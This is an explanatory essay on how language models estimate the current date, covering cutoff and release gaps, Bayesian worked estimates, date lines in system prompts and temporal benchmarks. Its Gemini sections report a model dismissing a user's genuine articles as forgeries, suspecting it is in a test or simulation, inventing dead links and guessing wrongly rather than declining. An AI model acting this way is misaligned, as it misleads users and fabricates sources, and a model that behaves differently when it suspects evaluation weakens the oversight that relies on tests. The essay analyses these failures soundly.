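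The dates developers give sometimes show that a model's knowledge is thin for the last months of its training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic puts the end of reliable knowledge at February 2025, five months before the end of the training data. A model without better information might therefore estimate the end of its training data by adding about three months to the point where its detailed knowledge fades.

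### From cutoff to retirement

The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release is easier to check. Each gap in the table starts at the end of the cutoff month unless the developer gives an exact cutoff date.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Aug 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 Oct 2023 | 18 July 2024 | 9 to 10 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | 6 Dec 2024 | 11 months |
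| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | Nov 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Sept 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 Sept 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | 4 months |

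(The date for Gemini 3 Pro is that of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), and the date for GPT-6 Astra is the day OpenAI's model reached Amazon's cloud service.)

Every gap is at least about two months, but the gaps have shrunk. In this table, they range from six to eleven months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and from two to six months for those released in 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* noted the trend in 2025. The trend is weaker at Anthropic than elsewhere, because the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already only about two months in 2024.

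Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that some of the training data for Opus 5 dates from July 2026, the month of its release. But a model trained on a little text from July and much more from May may still treat May as the present.

How long people use a model after release varies more. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company withdrew from its own developer platform in 2026. Judging by the dates in their technical names, six of them had been available for 12 to 16 months, and the other two, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Opus 3, for about two years. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users of its app afterward, and its help page still listed Opus 3 in mid-2026, almost three years after the model's August 2023 cutoff.

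Models also stay in service after newer ones come out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, 21 months after the end of its reliable knowledge. Amazon has promised to keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 2027, more than 16 months after its cutoff. Models like Llama have no retirement date, because anyone can download the weights and keep running their own copy.

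A model can remain available after its popularity has faded. If people used Fable 5.1 evenly for a year from its release on 1 September 2026, a third of that use would fall in 2026 and two thirds in 2027. But Fable 5.2 replaced it as Anthropic's newest Fable model after only ten weeks, so use of Fable 5.1 probably peaked early. Retirement dates show how long use can last, but the average conversation takes place well before then.

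### A worked estimate

Suppose a model's detailed knowledge fades around the end of September 2025. It adds three months because the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered in training data, which puts its estimated cutoff at the end of December 2025. It then estimates probabilities for the time from cutoff to release and the time from release to the current conversation. The figures here are invented but roughly consistent with the dates above.

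The gap is three months with a probability of 50%, six months with 30% and nine months with 20%. The conversation falls in the first year after release with a probability of 60%, in the second year with 30% and in the third with 10%, and is equally likely to fall at any time within each year. The probability of each calendar year is then

P(year) = Σ P(gap) × P(year | gap)

If the gap is three months, for example, the model is released at the end of March 2026. Nine of its first twelve months of use fall in 2026, so the probability that the current year is 2026 is 60% × 9/12 = 45%.

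| Gap | Probability of gap | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 45% | 37.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 30% | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| 9 months | 20% | 15% | 52.5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Weighted average | | 34.5% | 42.75% | 18.5% | 4.25% |

The most likely year is 2027, and there is a 96% chance that the year is 2026, 2027 or 2028. The year cannot be 2025, when the training text ends, because every possible release date falls in 2026.

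The choice between 2026 and 2027 depends on the assumptions. If all use fell in the first year after release, the probability would be 57.5% for 2026 and 42.5% for 2027. A model also learns about release gaps from text about older models. If its training text ended in 2025, most of the gaps described there would be six months or more, and the model would overestimate its own gap if gaps had since shrunk. If the gap is known to be three months, the first row of the table applies, and 2026 is again more likely.

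### What a clue adds

A conversation often contains hints about the date. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment the model should make:

P(year | clue) = P(clue | year) × P(year) / Σ P(clue | y) × P(y)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible years. How much a clue shifts the estimate depends on how much more likely the clue would be in one year than in another.

Suppose a company releases one numbered phone every autumn, and number 7 was its newest at the cutoff. A user asks which case fits her number 9. On the usual schedule, number 9 would go on sale in autumn 2027. For each year, the third column below gives the chance that a user asking about this company's phones would mention number 9. The chance is 1% in 2026, to allow for typing errors and rumours, and highest in 2028, when number 9 is the newest phone for most of the year.

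| Year | Before the clue | Chance of the clue | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34.5% | 1% | 0.345% | 2.7% |
| 2027 | 42.75% | 10% | 4.275% | 33.2% |
| 2028 | 18.5% | 40% | 7.4% | 57.5% |
| 2029 | 4.25% | 20% | 0.85% | 6.6% |

The products add up to 12.87%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One product name moved the best guess from 2027 to 2028 and almost ruled out 2026. If the company had skipped a number, the guess would be a year too late, so a model should raise the 2026 and 2027 figures in the third column slightly to allow for that possibility.

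A report of an event, by contrast, sets an earliest possible current date. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, published a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. According to the passage, Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, and both events came after Opus 5's training data ended.

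If the model in the example received the same notice, it could rule out every date before 1 July 2026. Those dates had a total probability of 7.5%. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.925 gives 29.2% for 2026, 46.2% for 2027, 20% for 2028 and 4.6% for 2029.

That calculation assumes the notice is equally likely to appear at any later date. But a company would probably remove it once users stopped asking about the suspension, so the notice also makes the months just after July 2026 more likely. Willison's post is dated 9 August, less than six weeks after Anthropic restored access.

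Current models can pick out clues of this kind when asked. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked several models what they could infer from the conversation alone about the world after their training. Claude Opus 4.7 inferred from the digits in Haiku 4.5's technical name that Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 on or around 1 October 2025, although Anthropic's retirement schedule suggests 15 October. In a programming tool, Opus 4.7 also noticed a reference to Linux 7.0 and treated that version as news from after its training cutoff.

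The system prompts of GPT-5.5 and of Claude's chat version already included the date, 9 May 2026, so these transcripts do not show that the models could have worked it out unaided.

### Scoring the possible replies

Suppose a user asks the model in the example what year it is, and there are no clues. The model could refuse to answer, saying it has no way of knowing. It could state its cutoff year, 2025, as a fact. Or it could reply that the year is probably 2027, though 2026 and 2028 are also possible.

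One way to compare these replies is the Brier score. Turn the reply into a probability p for each year, and let o be 1 for the actual year and 0 for every other year. Then

score = Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A reply that assigns 100% probability to the actual year scores 0, and one that assigns 100% to a wrong year scores 2.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probabilities it really holds. If it believes q but reports p, its expected score is

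Σ (p − q)² + Σ q(1 − q)

The second sum doesn't depend on the reply. The first is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster can't expect to gain by overstating or understating its certainty.

A refusal contains no probabilities, so the table treats it as an even split over the five years from 2025 to 2029. The table also includes a fourth reply, which states the best guess as if it were certain. The reply with a range uses the full set of probabilities from the worked estimate, and the last column weights each outcome by those same probabilities.

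| Reply | If 2026 | If 2027 | If 2028 | If 2029 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "It is 2025" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "It is 2027" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.15 |
| "Probably 2027", with a range | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

Stating the cutoff year as a fact always gets the worst possible score. Adding two years and stating the result just as confidently scores better, but still worse than refusing. The guess with a range has the best expected score, though it scores worse than a refusal if the year is 2028 or 2029.

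The expected scores are calculated as if the model's own assumptions were correct, so they can't be used to check those assumptions. Recalculating them under a different assumption does show how much an error would lower the score. If all use falls in the first year after release, the same reply has an expected score of 0.58, which is still better than refusing. After the clue about the phone, a reply with the updated probabilities has an expected score of 0.55.

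### Objections

A model also runs before its release, while its developer trains and tests it. The current date is then close to its cutoff, so assuming that a year or more has passed would make its answers worse. The worked estimate left this possibility out. In that example, every date between the cutoff and release falls in 2026, so an 8% probability that the conversation is part of training or testing is enough to make 2026 the most likely year.

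Even in a test, a model has reason to guess a year later than 2025, because the test also takes place after 2025. A wrong guess also does less harm in a test than in real use. A model that guesses 2027 in a 2026 test loses a mark, but a user who gets an answer based on 2025 may miss a deadline. Unless the context suggests a test, it makes sense for the model to give more weight to the dates when someone might rely on its answer.

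A warning about the date in every reply would annoy people, but a model can use its estimate of the date without mentioning it. Most questions have the same answer in 2026 as in 2028, so replies to them need no warning. A question about the newest phone probably has a different answer in each of those years, so a short caveat is useful. When the user asks what year it is, "probably 2027, but I can't check" is enough.

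## Telling a model the date, and why some models doubt it

A developer can make most of this estimation unnecessary by writing the date into the model's context. Chat products automatically insert it into the system prompt. But some models have rejected a correct date. In the best-known case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro labeled real articles from 2025 as fake.

### Who supplies the date

Whether a model is given the date depends on how people access it. In June 2025, tanaikech compared Gemini in Google's consumer app, in AI Studio (Google's website for developers to try its models) and in a Python program. In the app, Gemini gave the right date and replied that it received the date and time with each request. In the other two, it didn't give the right date.

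Anthropic's website and apps start every conversation with a system prompt that includes the current date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. A company that builds a tax assistant on Claude should therefore add the date itself. Otherwise, the model may have to guess whether a filing deadline has passed.

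OpenAI adds some information for developers too. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone posting on the company's behalf confirms that it appends a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message. They explain that without this sentence, the model lacks information about its cutoff and makes more mistakes about the past year. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 also receives the date. He asked for it through the API, with no system prompt of his own, and got the correct answer, 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling the model only to speak French, it gave the same date in French.

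### What the instructions ask for

A date line alone doesn't tell a model what to do when a user mentions something that happened after its cutoff. Developers have handled this in different ways. Anthropic publishes its prompts in English on pages in several languages, including *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its guide to writing prompts, offers text for developers to copy. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the message format it published for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models (OpenAI, 2025).

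| Instructions | Current date | Cutoff | Claims about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | Yes | August 2023 | Answer as an informed person of August 2023 would |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Yes | End of June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny without a search |
| Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash | The year, plus any date the developer supplies | January 2025 | No rule, but use the supplied date in searches |
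| OpenAI's format for gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | No rule in the sample message |

Anthropic tells Opus 3 to imagine a well-informed person from August 2023 talking to someone from the current date. Such a person would realise that they had missed some news and would have no grounds to call a later event false. The prompt contains no rule for claims the model can't check, so the model has to work this out from the comparison. Anthropic used the same wording in the version of 29 May 2026, when Opus 3's knowledge was about 33 months old, up from less than 11 months in July 2024.

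The Fable 5.1 prompt keeps the comparison, changes its date to June 2026 and adds explicit rules. When asked about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. Suppose that in December 2026 a user mentions that a minister resigned in October. Without a search, Fable 5.1 should neither confirm nor deny the resignation. It can say that its information ends before October and help with the rest of the request.

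Applied literally, the rule is too cautious about events that were almost certain to happen, such as a World Cup final scheduled for July 2026. It also doesn't help the model judge how plausible a claim is. A minister's resignation is much more plausible than an alien landing, even though the model can verify neither.

Google's advice deals with the narrower problem of outdated search queries. A model that assumes it is 2024 may search for "best phones 2024" and get old results. Google therefore suggests telling Gemini 3 Flash that it must follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adding the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." This advice suggests that supplying the date alone did not always work. The added sentence will become false on 1 January 2027 unless the developer updates it, so it is safer to have software fill in the year.

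OpenAI's format has one line for the cutoff and one for the current date. Its software library treats the current date as the day the conversation started, which can be wrong if the user returns days later and the model has no clock tool. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update of 18 August 2026 to the Model Spec, a separate document with OpenAI's rules on behaviour, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both subjects are relevant to news from after the cutoff, though the notes do not mention dates.

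### Gemini 3 Pro and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had tried the model a day early. Mowshowitz (2025) reproduces Karpathy's own account in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*.

Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It disputed this and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. When he then gave it articles and images from 2025, it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the supposed giveaways. When he showed it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

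Karpathy later noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

He suspected that he had used an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt gave an earlier year, the model was following the date it was given, and the people who wrote the prompt were partly at fault. But an out-of-date prompt can't explain what other users saw after the release. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, used Gemini 3 to edit an issue. By her account, which Mowshowitz also quotes, the system prompt gave the correct date of 18 November 2025. In the reasoning it wrote before its answer, the model still placed the real world in 2023 or 2024. It treated her newsletter as fiction set in the future and GPT-5, released that August, as an invention. The model then returned the edits she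 had asked for, and nothing in its answer showed that it had taken the newsletter for fiction.

The problem continued into 2026, even with search switched on. In February, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, the name the Trump administration had given the Department of Defense five months earlier. The model named the right person, but its reasoning treated the 2026 dates in its search results as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, or its behaviour was being tested. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after writing a lot of extra text about which imaginary situation it might be in.

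The final answer isn't always sensible. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool says a Gemini Pro model offered to add references to a website about a war. Every link the user checked led to a missing page because the model had invented the links. The model then explained why it took 2026 to be in the future. The same request in the Gemini app produced several good, current links. The post doesn't give the version of the coding model, and one user's experience can't show how common the error is. None of these reports covers Gemini 3.8 Flash or the Gemini 4 models, so they don't show whether Google has fixed the problem.

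### Where the reasoning fails

Before Gemini 3, another Gemini model also doubted the date. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* includes the reasoning it wrote in April 2025, after a user had told it the date. A shortened version follows.

1. The user states that today is 3 April 2025.
2. The model's "internal clock and data" put the date in April 2024.
3. The two years differ.
4. The user has probably made a typing error. Other possibilities are that the user really believes it is 2025, is testing the model, or has a computer with the wrong date.
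5. The model should politely give the date as 3 April 2024.

The main mistake is in the second step. The model has no internal clock, and its data can show only that the present is no earlier than the latest events it learned about, but it treated that earliest possible date as the current one. In the fourth step, all its explanations place the error with the user or the user's computer. They leave out the most likely explanation, that the model's information was a year old.

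Gemini 3 also argued that reports of events it didn't know about were fake, because it would know about the events if they had happened. This reasoning works for major events from well before the cutoff but fails for later ones.

Let s be the probability that the event, if it happened, came after the model's knowledge ends. Let r be the probability that the model remembers an event of this kind from before that point. Then

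P(no memory | event happened) = s + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

If the event did not happen, the model should have no memory of it, so the probability of a missing memory is about 1. Suppose the model starts with a 50% probability that the event happened, and r is 95%. If s is zero, the formula gives 5%, and the missing memory lowers the probability of the event to about 5%. If s is 90%, the formula gives 90.5%, and the probability of the event falls only to 47.5%. For an article about November 2025 and a model whose training text ends in January 2025, s is 1, so the missing memory is no evidence against the article.

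The article is evidence about the date. Suppose, with invented figures, that if late 2025 has arrived, one conversation in 100 contains a genuine article from that time, and if it has not, one in 10,000 contains a forged one. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Probability of late 2025 or later, before the article | After the article |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 80% | 99.8% |

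One article is enough for a model to accept the date if it starts with a reasonable estimate of how long people use language models. But a model that is almost certain the year is 2024 can calculate correctly from that starting point and still conclude that the article is probably forged. It then has to explain how such a good forgery was made, which may be why Gemini's explanations became so elaborate.

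More articles from the same person add less evidence than the first, because someone who forged one would probably forge others. Search results are better evidence because the user does not choose them. This may be why a search changed Gemini's answer when all of Karpathy's articles had not. But if the model treats the search engine as part of a test too, it predicts the same results whether the year is 2024 or 2026, so no number of searches will change its estimate. This was the problem in February 2026. A model needs a strong reason to assume the results are fake, because someone would have to build many consistent fake pages, whereas an ordinary search in 2026 returns pages from 2026 anyway.

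### Possible causes

Nobody outside Google can examine how it trained these models, so the proposed causes are conjectures. Some users suspect a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. A model trained to distrust such text might also distrust any surprising page. This could explain the distrust of Karpathy's articles and the search results. It fits Blair's case less well, because the date came from the system prompt, the text a model should trust most, and because Gemini 2.5's first explanation was a typing error, not an attack.

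Developers train models on large numbers of made-up tasks, many of which resemble tests. Blair's own conjecture is that Gemini 3 had so much of this training that it came to expect a test everywhere, and that Google kept the habit because it raised scores. As evidence, she reports that the model often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and that during a casual coding task it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65%. Those figures are weak evidence, partly because she got the evaluation figures by asking for a probability, which itself raises the possibility of a test. The mentions of tests in the February reasoning are better evidence because they were unprompted.

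A simpler explanation is that Google never trained the models to expect their knowledge to be out of date. That would explain the missing item in Gemini 2.5's list without assuming that the models are especially suspicious of users. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 imagined simulations where Gemini 2.5 imagined typing errors. The causes could also work together, since one could make a model assume too early a year and another could shape how it explains the mismatch.

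A tendency to guess instead of declining to answer may also have contributed. Mowshowitz cites a test of factual knowledge in which Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 26%. A model with this tendency seems more likely to call an unfamiliar event false than to reply that it can't tell.

Google describes a related behaviour in its Gemini 3 guide for cloud users. If a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by stating that crabs are fictional, the model may go back to its training data. Google recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. This could make a model accept a correct date, but it would work just as well for a false one. Unlike the claim about crabs, a true statement about 2026 needn't contradict anything in the training data,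 but a model that can't distinguish information that postdates its training data from information that contradicts it will resist both.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer could train versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as whether their training includes examples of being out of date. The developer could then give them the same real articles from after the cutoff and compare how often each version calls the articles fake.

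### When the supplied date is wrong

Accepting every date without question would cause different errors. The bug report *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes one. A developer told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the local date and time in Bogotá, 10:39 pm on Thursday 13 August 2026, and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly, but when the developer attached OpenAI's web search tool, it answered Friday 14 August without running a search. The tool had added about 4,400 tokens (small pieces of text) to the context, apparently including the date in UTC, the international standard time, which is five hours ahead of Bogotá.

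The developer tried marking the local date as authoritative, repeating it after the user's message, adding the time zone and giving the tool the user's location, but none of these worked. In the developer's product, the model wrote the next day's date into reminders every evening. The two supplied dates were consistent, since 10:39 pm on Thursday in Bogotá is 3:39 am on Friday in UTC. A model could have reconciled them by converting one to the other.

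Some developers supply a false date on purpose. In February 2026, a user who wanted to test a scheduling program against a fixed set of search results told four models to behave as though the date was 6 February (*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that OpenAI's system message outranked the developer's instruction. GPT-5.2 may not have received conflicting dates, since the hidden instructions that another user quoted for it contain no date.

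In that test, Gemini 3 Pro gave a date in 2026 with a stated confidence of 100%, in the same month that it treated 2026 as imaginary when reasoning about the news. As with the prompted years in van Adrichem and colleagues' study, a model can repeat a date without using it elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 did something similar in a document review that Karl_Ernst posted in *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*. It correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, then described events from January to March 2025 as being in the future and suggested that the document might be a scenario. A date line could not have helped here, because the model already had the right date. Someone replied in the thread that this was a model quality issue and asked whether Karl_Ernst had tried a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

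The cutoff in a prompt can be wrong too. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, citing its system prompt, and did not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, and a third also got the June 2024 answer. A cutoff 14 months too early can therefore stop a model from using facts it learned in training. Under a rule like Fable 5.1's, it would also make the model treat those facts as claims it could not verify.

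Training can also make a model behave differently depending on the year given in its prompt, so a false date may affect the model's behavior as well as the facts in its answer.

### Which evidence should count

OpenAI's format ranks messages by authority, with the system message first, then the developer's, the user's, the model's own and finally the output of tools. The ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but it is a poor guide to the date, because a search result may be right when the system message is out of date. For a question of fact like this, a model should judge each source by how it got its date and how it usually goes wrong.

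| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date inserted by software | The present date, usually to within a day | Wrong time zone, old prompt, deliberate test date |
| Dated pages from the model's own search | A present no earlier than the newest page | Forged or misdated pages |
| Emails, logs and photos from the user | A present no earlier than the newest item | Wrong clock on the device |
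| The user's statement of the date | The present date | Typing error, joke, role-play |
| The latest events in the training text | A present no earlier than those events | The present may be years later |

A model can therefore use its memory to rule out a date that is too early, but not one that is too late. Suppose a model's training text runs to June 2026. If the system prompt gives the date as December 2026, nothing in the model's memory conflicts with that, and it should accept the date. If the prompt gives March 2025, the model remembers more than a year of later events, so either the date is a mistake or the developer wants the model to answer as if it were March 2025.

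A date far beyond a model's cutoff deserves more scrutiny, but the threshold should be generous because people use some models for years after their cutoffs. A date two or three years after the cutoff is more likely to come from ordinary use of an older model than from a mistake. A date in 2126, however, is much more likely to be a typing error or part of a piece of fiction than the result of a century of use.

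When two plausible dates differ by a day, the model should check the time zones and use the user's local date for reminders and deadlines. If it can't tell which date is local and the answer depends on that, it should ask the user. When the dates differ by a year or more, a search can usually show which is right, as it eventually did for Karpathy. If the model has no search tool, a recent date from the user is still better evidence than the model's memory, because people nearly always know what year it is.

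A model can accept the date without believing everything a user says has happened since its cutoff. Gemini 3 could have agreed that the year was 2025 without confirming that any particular article was real. It had no good reason to call the articles fake, and it could have discussed them on the assumption that they were real.

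## Answering as of a named date

A model that has correctly identified the current date can still wrongly apply it to a question about another date. The correct answer to "Who was president of the United States on 9 November 2020?" does not depend on the date in the system prompt, because the question gives its own date.

Suppose a model knows every American presidential term since 2001, and in December 2026 a user asks who was president on 1 July 2022. The correct answer is Joe Biden, whose term included that date. If the model instead picks the president whose term includes today's date, it answers Donald Trump, which is wrong even though the model has every fact right, including today's date. The same mistake would go unnoticed on the question about 9 November 2020, because Trump was president then and is president again in December 2026. To detect the mistake, a test needs questions for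 which the two dates give different answers.

### Matching facts to dates

In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,000 headlines about events from 2018 to 2024 and tested whether open models could date them. They put a date in front of each headline, such as "It is April 13, 2022", and compared the probabilities a model gave the whole text with different years filled in. If the most probable year was correct, they did the same for the months of that year, and then for the days of the month.

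The best model, Gemma-2 27B, chose the correct year for 55.2% of events. It then chose the correct month for 42.1% of those, and the correct day for 9.0% of the events with the right year and month, which gives 2.1% for the exact date. When the researchers reworded headlines that the model had dated correctly, it chose the correct year only 39% of the time.

These models are now old, and the test goes from event to date, while users usually ask the reverse. The probabilities also cover the date itself, so a year to which the model assigns a high probability in any text has an advantage.

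In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models what was true on a given date, such as who ran Apple on 1 January 1998. They took facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, and tested 15 models, all of which are now old. They then repeated the questions, each preceded by a passage about the present-day answer. For example, they put a paragraph on Trump's election victory in November 2024 before a question about the American president in July 2007.

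| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, with the passage | Answered from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55% | 27% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 48% | 10% | 78% |

When given only the question, GPT-4o gave the present-day answer 0.8% of the time and Phi-4 7.1%. Most of their errors were names from other periods or irrelevant answers. So when a question names its date and the prompt contains nothing else, models seldom answer for the present instead. They more often fail to recall who held the position. Scores averaged about 80% for heads of state but 26% for the leaders and other changing details of organisations, which people write about less.

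The passage brings the confusion back because it contains a true statement about the wrong date, which Phi-4 and Qwen mostly copied. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the passage, the share of GPT-4o's answers that came from it rose from 15% to 40%. Real search results lowered accuracy less than these specially written passages, probably because many had little to do with the question. Phi-4 still answered 39% of questions correctly with retrieved Wikipedia text. But a web search made in 2026 for a fact about 2007 can easily return a page about 2026, so a model with a search tool needs to check the date of what it finds against the date in the question.

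The models also did worse when they had to work out the reference date. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one office-holder and a date, and asked who held the office a certain number of days later. It answered 45% of these questions correctly, and 60% when they gave the gap in years.

### Keeping to a period during a conversation

People rarely repeat a date in every question. Someone who asks who the British prime minister was in 2012, and then who the deputy prime minister was, expects the second answer to be about 2012 too. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether models keep to the earlier date. Its benchmark, ChronoScope, contains 1,469,628 short conversations generated from Wikidata. The first question in each conversation names a date, and later ones may leave it out, name a new date, or move to a related person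 or organisation.

A model drifts when it gives the present-day answer in place of the one for the period under discussion. The researchers recorded both answers where they could, taking 2025 as the present, and calculated

drift = (wrong answers that match the present-day answer) / (questions with a present-day answer on record)

They ran each conversation in three ways. In the first, they replaced the model's earlier replies with the correct answers. In the second, they left the model's own replies in place, as in ordinary use. In the third, they gave the model only the current question. They used the system prompt to instruct every model to keep to the period set earlier unless the user changed it.

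| Model | Correct replies shown: correct | Drift | Own replies shown: correct | Drift | Question only: correct | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.1% | 16.3% | 29.4% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 25.4% | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 22.6% | 18.8% | 28.4% | 11.4% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 18.8% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 1.2% |

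The last column is best read as a baseline, because a model that sees only an undated question has good reason to answer for the present. Including the earlier conversation cut GPT-4's drift from 29.2% to 16.3%. But GPT-4 still answered for 2025 roughly one time in six, even though the date was in the conversation and the system prompt contained an instruction to keep to it.

Atri and colleagues' figures for the smaller models don't support their claim that drift is the dominant error. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 69% of questions wrongly with the correct replies in view, but its drift was only 4.2%, so most of its errors must have been of another kind. A model can't drift to a present-day answer it doesn't know, which is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that models with stronger knowledge of the present have more trouble setting it aside. Repeating the date in every question would have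 shown how many errors came from losing track of the period and how many from not knowing the fact, but none of the three versions does this.

Accuracy fell in longer conversations. With its own earlier replies included in the conversation, GPT-4 got the last question right in 35% of two-question conversations and 12% of five-question ones. Some of that decline is unrelated to dates, because a wrong name in one reply leads to a wrong answer to any later question about that person. Rewording 10,000 of the conversations hardly changed GPT-4's results, so the stiff, computer-generated phrasing probably didn't cause the low scores. The models were one or more generations old when the study appeared, and nobody has published ChronoScope scores for the leading models of late 2026.

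### Answering as if later events were unknown

A user who asks for an answer "as of 2008" may want to know what was true in 2008 or what people knew then. In January 2009, the government first estimated that American output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. Later estimates put the fall at more than 8%. Someone who wants to know how bad the recession was needs the later figure, but a historian reconstructing what officials believed at the time needs the first one. To help the historian, a model has to leave out what it learned from later text.

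The questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* are of this second kind. The instruction told each model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had learned nothing later. As reported above, the answers changed far more often on direct questions than on questions that a later event affects indirectly. One indirect question asks a model answering as of 2015 whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in Britain in 2021. The right answer is yes, because the Brexit referendum had not yet taken place.

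A third set of questions was about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate of about 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because a reply counted as a success if it moved even slightly closer to the old meaning.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference between direct and indirect questions. A model succeeded if its answer changed after the instruction, so a model that already expected the Olympics in 2020 without any instruction had nothing to change and counted as a failure. Asai and colleagues used the same questions and one of the same instructions, but kept only the direct and indirect questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. By the same measure, GPT-4o then succeeded on 64.7% of direct questions and 56.7% of indirect ones, a gap of eight points. The rates in the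 original study were 85.5% and 14.4%, a gap of 71 points.

Asai and colleagues also applied a stricter measure to the indirect questions, used in the table, which requires the model to give the answer that fits the cutoff, not just a different one. Besides having models restate the cutoff, they tried asking for a short reminder of relevant facts with their years.

| Added to the instruction | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Indirect | GPT-4o, direct | Indirect |
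|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1% | 39.0% | 64.7% | 50.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.8% | 32.6% | 71.0% | 25.1% |
| Restate the cutoff | 76.7% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| Recall dated facts | 70.6% | 43.6% | 68.5% | 55.1% |
| Restate, then recall | 80.3% | 58.6% | 74.3% | 66.4% |

Thinking step by step helped both models on direct questions but hurt them on indirect ones. Asai and colleagues suspect that a model reasoning at length about the Tokyo Olympics is likely to mention the pandemic, which then influences its answer.

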